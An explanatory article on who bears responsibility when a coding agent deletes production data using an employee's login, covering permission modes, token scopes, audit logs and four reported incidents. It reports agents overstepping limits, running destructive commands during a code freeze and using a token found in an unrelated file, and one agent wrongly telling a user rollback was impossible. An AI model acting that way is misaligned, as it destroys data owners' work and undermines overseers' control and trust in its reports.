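# Who is responsible when a coding agent damages systems under an employee's account

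## The parties, the account and the kinds of responsibility

A coding agent is software, built on a language model, that writes code and runs commands itself. Claude Code, Cursor and Devin are examples. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, changes them, runs programs and checks the results, often over many steps. Much of this requires access to the company's systems. The agent often has delegated access, meaning it uses the developer's own login, role (a bundle of permissions) or token (a string of characters that works like a password for software). If it then deletes a database, the records may show only the developer's account.

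Who is responsible for the damage depends on several bodies of law, the contracts between the companies involved and the rules of the workplace. These do not always make the same person responsible.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guidance document from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an AI agent. It distinguishes the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people supervise it. A coding agent that can only read files may work unsupervised without destroying anything. The danger arises when an agent has wide permissions and little supervision.

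Autonomy also makes it harder to trace a loss to somebody's decision. A person who asks a chatbot to draft an email reads the draft and decides whether to send it. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on tort liability (liability for civil wrongs other than breach of contract), contrasts that short chain of causes with the long, branching chain that an agentic system produces, which neither the user nor the developer may be able to follow.

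### An invented incident

Suppose a company pays $24,000 a year for a coding agent. One of its developers, who earns $8,000 a month, asks the agent to repair a test environment, a copy of the system where staff try out changes. Using the developer's account, the agent deletes the production database, the live one that customers depend on.

The company loses $600,000: $150,000 to restore the data, $250,000 in credits to customers, and $200,000 in lost sales. Lawyers call the lost sales a consequential loss, meaning one that follows from the direct damage, and contracts often exclude liability for such losses.

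The loss is 25 times the yearly price of the tool, so a full refund of a year's price would cover 4% of it. The loss also equals 75 months of the developer's pay before tax. Real companies have had similar accidents. Baba Aissa reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (2026) that the founder of PocketOS lost three months of customer data in nine seconds in April 2026 and blamed Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others.

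### What each party controls

The employee, here the developer, controls the instruction. In this case it is "Repair the test environment", which does not mention deletion or production. The developer also decides how closely to watch the agent's work and answers any approval requests on screen.

The employer decided what the developer's account may do, and therefore what a coding agent can do through it. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. That is sensible, but it would not have protected this database if the developer's own role included the right to delete it. The employer also chooses the tool and can keep its own backups.

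The tool vendor is the company that sells the coding agent, such as Cursor, Replit or Amazon (for its product Kiro). It controls the product's design, including which commands the software runs immediately, which it blocks and which need a person's approval first. The model developer is the company that trained the underlying language model. That training shapes how the model behaves, for instance whether it responds to a request for a "repair" by wiping something and starting again. One company may be both, as Anthropic is, since it trains the Claude models and sells Claude Code.

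The cloud host is the company whose servers run the database. Its rules determine whether a single command can destroy a database, whether the customer has a waiting period in which to cancel the deletion, and whether the host's backups are deleted along with the original. The harmed customers are the last party, and they control none of this.

Other lists are longer. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, includes the suppliers of training data, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary of its statement by Whittaker, a member of the statement's expert group. IMDA adds the providers of platforms and connected tools. The six parties above are usually enough when an agent deletes a database.

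Control over a single step can be shared, and the approval setting is the best example. This is the setting that decides which actions a coding agent must ask a person about first. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the manual for Claude Code, sets out the order of priority for a session started in a terminal:

1. an option that the user types when starting the program;
2. a settings file, which may belong to the user, the project or the whole organisation;
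3. the default that Anthropic built in.

The default mode depends on the subscription. On individual and small-team plans, a session normally starts in "auto mode", in which a second model reviews risky actions in place of the user. On an Enterprise plan, it starts in manual mode, and the user has to approve most commands. An employer can set a different starting mode for everyone, but its staff can still switch to auto mode unless the employer disables that too. So if a coding agent deleted something without asking, the user, the employer or the vendor may have chosen the mode that allowed it, and someone has to check the settings to find out which.

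Anthropic's list of actions that need a person's approval in every mode includes commands that remove critical folders, but it has no general entry for databases. IMDA, by contrast, uses deleting a database as its example of a step that should wait for a human even when the software otherwise works alone.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigns responsibility roughly along this chain. It separates the language model, the coordinating software around it and the outside tools, and makes each component responsible for what it accepts from the one before. When the model proposes a command, the coordinating software is responsible for accepting it and activating the tool, and the database service is responsible for allowing the access.

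This is a good way to find the points at which something could have stopped the deletion. It does not identify who can pay, because software has no money and no legal personality, so one still has to ask which person or company is responsible for each component. The contracts may also assign responsibility quite differently. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared the terms of nine AI coding tools and found that they make the user responsible for the output, however much the software did by itself.

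### Four meanings of "responsible"

When a manager asks who is responsible for the deletion, the question can mean at least four things, and the person responsible can differ between them.

The question of responsibility may be about compensation, meaning who owes money to whom. Such a debt can arise from a contract or a tort. Oliver Wendell Holmes explains in Lecture III of *The Common Law* that the parties to a contract more or less fix their liabilities by agreement, whereas liability for a tort does not depend on the wrongdoer's earlier consent to bear the loss. The company has contracts with its customers and with the tool vendor. The customers probably have no contract with the model developer, so a claim against the developer would have to rest on tort or on a statute. A company that has compensated its customers may then bring a recourse claim to recover some of the cost from another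 party.

In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, and the court considers what a particular person did and, for most serious offences, what that person knew or intended. The size of the loss may affect the sentence, but a large loss does not make an honest mistake a crime. Someone who is acquitted may still owe compensation, because civil claims have their own tests and a lower standard of proof.

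Workplace discipline involves only the employer and the employee. It ranges from a warning to dismissal, and employers usually base it on the employment contract and the company's own rules. An employer may discipline a developer for breaking a rule even if no harm followed, and may keep a developer whose mistake cost a great deal.

The last meaning is easy to overlook because it needs no decision by anyone. Somebody bears the loss when nobody else can be made to pay. In the example the company is already $600,000 worse off before any lawyer becomes involved, and it stays that way unless a rule moves the loss to another party. There are several ordinary reasons why the loss might stay put:

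- Nobody broke a duty.
- Somebody did, but the company cannot prove that the breach caused the deletion.
- The party at fault has a liability cap in its contract, a term that limits how much the other side can recover.
- The party at fault does not have the money.

Lawyers disagree about how serious this problem is for AI. In a July 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission of England and Wales warned that there may be cases in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for harm from an AI system (reported in PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*). A speaker on the Taskforce's statement, quoted in the Law Gazette, accepted that harm from a reasonable, non-negligent decision to use AI raises a question. But he thought the liability gap was more theoretical than real, because in practice some person or organisation has decided to use the system.

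That may well be right for an injured outsider. It is less helpful to the company in the example, because the company itself decided to use the coding agent.

Blame tends to fall on the human operator closest to a failure, even when that person had little real control over it. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A developer whose name is on every line of the log is in that position. The log alone doesn't establish whether the developer also owes money, has committed an offence or can lose their job.

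### Four variants of the incident

The example leaves open how the coding agent came to delete the database. The four variants each give a different cause, but the loss and the account are the same in all of them.

In variant A, the developer clicked "approve" on the deletion. The click shows that someone with authority approved it, but not what that person understood, so this case is less simple than it looks. Farrag and Saber point out the same weakness in records of code change approvals.

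Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also tested 1,053 paid participants by including a plainly dangerous command in one request per session. Only 13.6% of them refused it, and the share fell to about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its own product, and the participants were not working on systems they cared about. A developer working on a real production database might be more careful, but the results still make it hard to treat every approval as a considered decision.

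In variant B, the employer, not the developer, chose to let the coding agent run without approval on an administrator role, which carries the widest permissions. The developer received no approval requests. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Its manual recommends that mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, where a mistake cannot spread. Anthropic also advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

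In variant C, the coding agent found a token that nobody had given it, perhaps in a file it was reading for another purpose, and used it. The developer's instruction did not cover this and the company had not granted the access, although someone had left a working token where the agent could find it. The model's behaviour, the product's design and the cloud host's decision to let that token delete a database matter more in this variant.

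In variant D, the developer used a personal subscription that the company had forbidden. The company's $24,000 agreement may therefore not cover the session, and the developer, rather than the company, accepted the terms under which the software ran. The tool may also start in a different mode. If it were Claude Code, a personal plan would normally start in auto mode, while the company's Enterprise plan would have started in manual mode.

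### The questions the rules have to answer

Before applying any rule, someone has to establish which commands ran, whether the developer or the coding agent issued them, and whether the logs distinguish between the two. Each body of rules then involves a different question about the deletion.

| Rules | Question |
|---|---|
| Agency law, on people who act for others, and vicarious liability, an employer's liability for wrongs its employee commits in the course of the job | When an outsider claims compensation, does the company answer for what happened under the developer's account? |
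| Employment law | How much of the $600,000 can the company recover from the developer, and can it dismiss the developer? |
| Computer misuse statutes | Did anyone enter or change a system without authorisation, that is, without permission in the statute's sense, and with the state of mind that the offence requires? |
| Terms of service | Which losses did the customer agree to carry, and what is the most it can recover from the tool vendor, the model developer or the cloud host? |
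| Negligence | Did any of the parties take less care than the law demands, and did that cause the loss? |
| Product liability | Does a coding agent count as a product, was it defective, and is a company's lost data the kind of damage the law covers? |
| Customer contracts and data protection law | What does the company owe its customers, and whom must it tell about the deletion? |
| Insurance | Does any policy pay for a loss that the company's own software tool caused through a valid account? |
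| Workplace policy | What had the company allowed, forbidden or told the developer to check? |

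## How a coding agent uses an employee's access and what the logs record

Because a coding agent usually works through the employee's login, the records of a deletion can be accurate and still mislead.

### From login to deletion

In the example, the developer signs in to the cloud host with a password and a code from a phone. The cloud host returns a token, and a program on the developer's laptop saves it so that the developer does not have to sign in again for every command.

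The developer then starts the coding agent. The laptop's operating system treats the agent like any other program the developer has opened, so it can read the developer's files and use sessions that are already open. It can reach the saved token and any others in the project folders. People often leave such credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

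When asked for a repair, the model proposes a command that deletes a database. The software around the model runs the command, which sends a request to the cloud host with the saved token attached. The cloud host confirms that the token is genuine, that it has not expired and that the developer's account has permission to delete this database. The request does not include the developer's instruction, so the cloud host cannot detect that the instruction concerned a test environment. It deletes the production database and logs the time, the action, the target and the developer's account.

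NIST objects that this arrangement undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that the person cannot credibly deny it. An innocent developer will struggle to show that the software issued a command, while a developer who did type it can blame the software. The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains login standards, likewise warns in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) that audit logs cannot distinguish an AI agent from the person whose credentials it uses.

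### What the token allows

A token's scope is the set of actions it permits. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. If the token in the example had covered only the test environment, the cloud host would have blocked the deletion, whatever command the model generated.

Companies often give a coding agent more access than its task requires because doing so is quicker. Limiting an agent to the minimum access it needs, known as least privilege, is also difficult. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable. Repairing a test environment may involve deleting a test database. It is therefore often more practical to restrict where the agent can act than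 to ban deletion, for instance by keeping test and production in separate cloud accounts.

Limiting a coding agent's access gives little protection if the agent can expand that access itself. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, but an automated check stopped it. Without such a check, a coding agent using a developer's account can assign any role the developer can.

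In Variant C, the coding agent finds a stray token. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so the log may show the account of a colleague who created the token a year ago and has never used the coding agent. A token also played a central role in the PocketOS deletion. NIST recommends short-lived tokens with narrow scopes and points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which makes a token useless without a matching cryptographic key. This helps against a thief who copies only the token, but it would help less if the key were in the same folder.

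### Three ways to identify a coding agent

The company has a choice about whose identity the coding agent uses. The simplest option is the employee's own, as in the example. An invented log entry for the deletion would look like this:

```
14:02:11 user=m.keller action=delete target=prod-db result=ok
```

Nothing in the entry indicates that software was involved.

A second option is a shared service account, which is an account for programs instead of people. Several developers' coding agents might use the same one:

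```
14:02:11 user=svc-build action=delete target=prod-db result=ok
```

This entry no longer identifies an employee who may have done nothing wrong, but it doesn't identify anyone else either. If twelve developers use the account, the company has to work out from other records whose session it was. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing assistant that runs on a shared account with broad permissions and places orders in breach of company rules. No named person is responsible for the assistant, and the evidence is scattered across chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs. The team took this shortcut for a familiar reason, which is that it had a deadline and the account already existed.

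The remaining option gives the coding agent a separate identity and records the person it acts for:

```
14:02:11 user=m.keller actor=coding-agent-07 action=delete target=prod-db result=ok
```

OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another service, already has a way to do this. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 internet standard also known as RFC 8693, set out how a program can trade one token for another. For a coding agent, the exchange would run as follows:

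1. The developer signs in and receives a token that identifies the developer.
2. The coding agent obtains a token that identifies the coding agent.
3. The coding agent sends both to the company's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, and requests access to a particular service.
4. The server checks whether this coding agent may act for this developer. If so, it issues a new token that contains both identities and a scope.
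5. The coding agent presents the new token to the cloud host.

In simplified form, the new token might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "m.keller",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-07" },
  "scope": "databases:delete"
}
```

The first "sub", short for subject, identifies the developer. The "act" field, short for actor, identifies whoever is using the developer's authority. The scope is separate from these identities, and in this token it permits the deletion even though everyone is identified correctly.

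Jones and colleagues distinguish delegation, in which the actor keeps its own identity, from impersonation, in which the service cannot tell the actor from the person. Their token exchange standard supports both and makes the coding agent's own token optional, so a company can adopt it and still have logs that show only the developer. Even with delegation, the cloud host has to copy the "act" field, which identifies the agent, into its log, and the standard does not require this.

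A coding agent may pass part of a task to another AI agent, which the standard can record by placing one "act" field inside another. But the standard lacks common rules for preserving and checking such a chain, according to Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds that existing specifications do not represent the actor consistently across different kinds of token. Both documents propose new rules. The same AI agent may also switch between working for a user and working independently, as South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) note in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. When a coding agent runs a scheduled job, for example, it isn't obvious whose name belongs in the "sub" field.

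A separate identity for the coding agent would help most in variants A and B, where the log would show at once that the agent sent the command. In variant C it might not help at all, because a coding agent that uses a stray bearer token acts under the token's identity instead of its own. In variant D the developer's personal tool would probably not be registered with the company's authorisation server, so the log would again attribute its commands to the developer.

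### NIST's work and what companies have adopted

In a concept paper that NIST published in February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked, among other things, how to link an AI agent's identity to a human's, how to handle authority that a person delegates, and how to make logs tamper-proof. They listed existing standards that might help, including OAuth, and named software development as a possible use case. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

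A separate NIST request for information, about the security of AI agents, drew similar advice. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare and the OpenID Foundation among those that supported distinct identities with limited permissions and fast revocation. Some of these companies sell identity products, which may help explain their support. But NIST has since reached much the same view, that AI agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them.

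In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens, which cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke them (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). The blog post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October.

NIST has not yet produced the practical guide it is considering for AI agents. In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page of the NIST centre in charge, still described the project as a potential one and invited comments. Meanwhile, Forkast's *What is agent identity* reports that Okta's service for managing AI agents' identities became generally available on April 30, 2026, although nobody had ratified a single standard for such identities by the middle of the year. A company whose coding agents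 still use staff logins is therefore ignoring NIST's advice but not breaking a finished NIST standard for AI agents.

### Approval settings and what a click proves

Scopes limit what a coding agent can do, and approval settings determine when it has to stop and ask. A typical product checks each proposed command against a list of rules, which may allow it, block it or require a person to decide. The user can often add rules while the agent is working by clicking "don't ask again".

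These rules can be much broader than they look. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that allowed shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Many of the rules let the agent run any program written in Python or another common language. Since a Python program can delete a database, a developer with such a rule has in effect allowed the deletion in advance, perhaps weeks earlier and with something else in mind. Auto mode suspends these very broad rules, but they apply again when the user leaves it.

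In variant A the developer clicked "approve" on the deletion itself, but may not have understood the request even after reading it carefully. For example, a request to run "reset.sh" does not show the file's contents, and the word "production" may appear only in a settings file that the command reads.

Most participants in Anthropic's test approved a plainly dangerous command, but users are more selective about plans. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This may be because plans are written for people to read and there are far fewer of them. Users may also reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it seems dangerous.

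Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found production-level harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, which came from users who had agreed to share their data. People who choose manual approval may do riskier work, so the difference doesn't prove that auto mode caused fewer accidents.

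NIST calls the underlying problem consent fatigue and compares it to an attack in which criminals keep sending login requests to someone's phone until they accept one. NIST believes reflexive approvals undermine the accountability they are supposed to create.

A click on "approve" is still some evidence that the developer knowingly allowed the action. If the developer took forty seconds to approve the only request of the day, and it read "permanently delete the production database", it would be hard to argue that the approval meant nothing. An approval given half a second after the sixtieth request appeared is much weaker evidence. An investigator therefore needs the exact wording of the request, the time the developer took to answer it, and the number of earlier requests.

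The default settings have also changed over time. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced the feature in March 2026, explains that the default was then to ask before every file change and shell command. By late August, new sessions on several plans started in auto mode. So "the developer used the default settings" can describe two quite different levels of supervision.

A sandbox, an isolated area where software can run without affecting the rest of the computer, depends less on people paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. A sandbox would protect the database in the example only if it also blocked the coding agent's access to either the production token or the cloud host.

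### The evidence and who holds it

Settling a dispute about the deletion requires more than one record. The cloud host's log shows which account was used, and the records on the developer's laptop are usually the best evidence of whether the coding agent was using it.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Who usually holds it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and the rest of the session | What the developer asked for and what the coding agent read | The developer's computer; often the tool vendor or model developer | Often weeks; company copies depend on the plan and contract |
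| Command history | Which commands ran, in what order and with what result | The developer's computer | Until the software deletes or overwrites it |
| Approval settings and rules | Whether the coding agent had to ask, and who decided that | The developer's computer, the project's files, the employer's central settings | Often only the current version survives |
| Approvals | What appeared on screen, and when someone accepted it | The session file; sometimes the tool vendor | Usually as long as the session file |
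| Token scopes | What the token allowed at the time | The employer's login system and the cloud host | Current scopes are easy to see; earlier ones require a log of changes |
| Cloud log | Account, action, target and time | The cloud host, with access for the employer | Months, or longer if the employer exports it |

Retention periods for logs vary widely. Amazon's cloud service keeps its basic history of administrative actions for 90 days, while Google's keeps the equivalent log for 400 days. In 2025, Claude Code deleted its session files, which record the conversation with the agent, from the user's computer after 30 days unless the user changed the setting. A company that starts investigating after two months could find a deletion by the agent in the cloud log but not the conversation that led to it.

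Some deletions do not appear in the cloud log. If the coding agent connects to the database and deletes its contents, the cloud host may record only that the database was running normally. The command would be in the database's own log if someone had turned on that kind of logging.

An investigator can separate the developer's commands from the coding agent's by matching the times in the session file with those in the cloud log. But the session file is an ordinary file on the developer's computer, and the developer may be able to edit it. An early copy helps both sides, and the developer may need it more than the employer. In variant D, the employer may be unable to get the session from the tool vendor because the account belongs to the developer.

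In US federal courts, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If records are lost because it didn't, and they can't be replaced, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge order measures to make up for the disadvantage to the other side. The judge can impose the harshest penalties only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

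### The coding agent's own explanation

After an accident, a coding agent's explanation of why it deleted the database is weak evidence of the cause. The agent will usually give a fluent answer when asked, often with an apology.

A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates other text, by producing a likely continuation of the conversation. It has no stored record of its reasons to look up. Its input includes the session so far, so it may list the commands correctly, but its explanation of why it chose them may still be a guess. In a new session, it may not have the commands either. The wording of the question also affects the answer, and "Why did you ignore my instructions?" makes a confession more likely even if the instructions didn't cover the case.

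Notes that the model wrote before the deletion are more useful than explanations it gives afterward, because nobody had yet asked it to account for what happened. The notes can still omit what influenced the command. An agent's factual statements can also be wrong. Replit's coding agent told a user that he could not recover a deleted database, but he then recovered it.

An investigator can still use the coding agent's explanation to decide where to look. If the explanation is that the agent found a token in a certain file, the investigator can check the file for that token and compare it with the one in the cloud host's log.

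## Reported incidents and who was blamed

Of four widely reported deletions by coding agents between July 2025 and September 2026, only the one at Amazon clearly involved an employee. Two of the best-known accidents happened to founders who were using the tools themselves. The distinction matters because vicarious liability and employment law are relevant only when the person using the agent works for somebody else.

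### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was using Replit to build an app for its members. Replit sells a coding agent and hosts the apps that customers build with it. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

The coding agent could access the live data because Replit's design at the time gave each app a single database for both development and live use. In its account of the incident, SaaStr admits that it had never imagined this and asks whether that was its own fault.

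Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. When some database queries came back empty, the coding agent ran destructive commands despite the freeze, deleting 1,206 records of executives and about as many company profiles. Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, as The Stack points out, so outsiders can't check what led to the deletion.

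He recovered the data with Replit's rollback function, although the coding agent had wrongly told him it would not work. The Stack was unsympathetic because Replit's quick-start guide described the function. The Stack also doubted that "production" was the right word for a hastily built pet project.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible (Fortune, 2025). He did not blame the customer. He also announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a planning-only mode for the coding agent. According to its current documentation, Replit gives each published app its own production database.

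Lemkin told Fortune that knowing more about AI wouldn't have prevented what happened, but he would have challenged the claim that the data was gone. That seems right, because a language model may not follow an instruction to freeze changes, and SaaStr found no way to enforce a freeze on Replit. Lemkin's only sure protection was to keep real data out of the app.

### Amazon's Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

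The employee case became public in February 2026, when the Financial Times published *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had let the coding agent Kiro change a system that customers use. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours.

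Employees also said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. They said a change like this would normally have needed a second person's approval, but the engineers had not required it.

Amazon published a reply the next day, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption had affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. Amazon told CRN that the region was one of its two in mainland China (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). It told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected".

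Amazon disputed less of the Financial Times account than the tone of its reply suggests. It called the interruption brief without saying how long it lasted, and it did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment. The main factual dispute is over a second incident, involving an older assistant called Amazon Q Developer, that several employees had described to the newspaper. Amazon first told the newspaper that both incidents were user error. In its published reply, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

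Neither side is a neutral witness. The employees were anonymous and some were sceptical of the tools, while Amazon sells Kiro to other companies.

Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and it tracked adoption closely, according to the Financial Times. An employer that presses its staff to use a tool will find it harder to describe that use as an individual engineer's choice.

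Amazon gave a similar explanation in March 2026, after several outages in its online shop. It acknowledged that in one outage an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. But it described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and blamed a user error that its systems had allowed to spread. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. If believing an AI tool's wrong answer counts as user error, then so does almost any mistake the tool makes, because somebody usually acts on the answer or allows the tool to.

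### PocketOS, Cursor and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway was the company's cloud host. On Friday, April 24, the coding agent was doing a routine task in a staging (test) environment when it found that a credential did not match.

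The coding agent tried to solve this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers. It needed a token to do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that he had created the token to add and remove web domains. The deletion took nine seconds. The command contained little more than the token, the operation name "volumeDelete", and an identification number, and nothing in it indicated that the volume held production data.

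The backups were deleted with the volume, and the most recent copy Crane could find was three months old. He restored it, so his customers could work again but without any recent bookings. On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest of the data.

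Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted Crane on Sunday, and the company restored the data within 30 minutes. Both men confirmed this to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site. The loss of "three months of data" reported in early headlines was therefore temporary.

Crane blamed "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". Cursor had advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and Railway's system had run the deletion without requiring confirmation. He put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility for the model. He treated the coding agent's written apology as a confession, although such explanations are weak evidence of why an agent ran a command.

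Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions, but Railway also accepted that its own system had contributed. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), Railway's published account, explains that customers had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume on the website, but deletions through the API, the interface that other programs use, took effect immediately. Railway added the 48-hour delay to the API within days. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented at the time.

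The Daily WTF, a website about software failures, also blamed PocketOS. The company had left a powerful token in a file, had not read the documentation about backups, and had apparently stopped making its own backups three months earlier. The site also assumes that PocketOS had turned off Cursor's approval requests, which may be true, but Crane's post does not mention the setting.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited permissions. According to Abdelwahab, narrower ones existed, but Railway's website did not make the choice obvious, and the easiest route produced a token for the whole account. The Daily WTF tested the tokens and found that even the narrowest kind could do anything within one environment. A token for changing the live service's domains could therefore also delete the live database. If that is correct, choosing a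 narrower token would have limited what the coding agent could reach but would not have prevented this deletion.

### The 48,000 files, September 2026

A developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The developer has removed the post, so this is the least certain of the four cases.

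A coding agent was repairing software that analyses historical prices of stock options. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* traces the damage to the rebuilding of a test environment. The folder contained junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else. The agent followed them into the live files and deleted those as well. It also damaged the project's Git repository, the record of earlier versions, so badly that the developer could not recover the history.

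Other Reddit users blamed the developer for having no copy on another server. SC Media UK mentions no employer, so the developer may have been working alone.

The coding agent had the same right to delete files that people normally have on their own computers, and no misconfigured role or stray token played a part. The agent misjudged which files the command would affect. A sandbox containing only the test environment would have protected the live files, and a remote copy would have made the loss much smaller.

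### Who bore the cost

| Incident | Who was using the coding agent | Closest variant of the invented incident | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Founder | None: the vendor's design gave access to live data | Lemkin; Replit promised a refund |
| Kiro | Employee | B, if Amazon set up the role | Amazon |
| PocketOS | Founder | C | PocketOS and its customers; Railway did the recovery work |
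| 48,000 files | Developer, perhaps working alone | None: the developer's own files | The developer |

Only Replit promised money. Masad wrote that the company would refund Lemkin "for the trouble", as NDTV reported, but he did not name an amount. Such refunds cost a vendor little and may cover only a small part of the loss, as in the invented incident.

Crane had "contacted legal counsel" by the time he wrote his post, which Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also reported. No lawsuit, settlement or refund over the PocketOS deletion appears to have become public since. The recovery removed much of what he might have claimed. The remaining losses were mostly labour. He spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, and the rental companies did emergency work of their own. Such losses are hard to price and often too small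 to justify a lawsuit.

Railway may also have helped partly because of the publicity. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. Another customer, who was missing rows from a database, asked on Railway's support forum about restoring an older version and was told that "we do not offer data recovery for user-initiated actions" (*Recover deleted rows from SQLite on Railway Volume*). The technical problems differed, and a deleted volume may be easier to restore than deleted rows. Even so, a company that loses a database has no assurance of the help PocketOS received unless its contract promises it.

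Amazon employed the engineer, sold the tool and ran the servers, so the cost stayed within the company however it divided the blame. More usually, an employee uses an outside vendor's tool on an outside host's servers, and the employer would have a choice of parties to pursue. None of the four cases clearly had that arrangement, so they offer limited evidence about an ordinary company's position.

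### Cyera's collection of cases

Four incidents are too few to show a pattern. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected many more for the security company Cyera. They started with 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from incident databases, safety research, the security press and online discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean, filter and group the records, and reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of them, an AI system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker.

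The researchers classified 137 cases as real-world damage. The most common kind was deletion of data or code, with 65 cases, followed by service disruption with 30, silent data corruption with 23 and financial losses with 19. The researchers attribute the deletions overwhelmingly to coding agents that ran without a confirmation step.

The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases. These add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344, and the researchers do not explain the difference. Some entries, such as robotaxis that stopped in traffic, have nothing to do with coding agents. Others are based on one user's bug report. According to the PocketOS entry, some data was permanently lost, although Railway and Crane had both announced its recovery a month earlier.

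Cyera also sells security products, including one called Agent Guardian, so it gains when companies worry about this risk. That is a reason not to rely on the exact figures, though it doesn't make the cases false. The researchers believe the true number of incidents is higher because companies keep such accidents quiet, which is plausible.

Only 27 of the cases found date from January to November 2025, and the number rose sharply from December. Coding agents spread quickly in the same period, so without knowing how many tasks they carried out, we cannot tell whether each task became riskier or agents did more of them. The cases are also categorized by type of harm, so the categories do not show how often the user was an employee or who paid.

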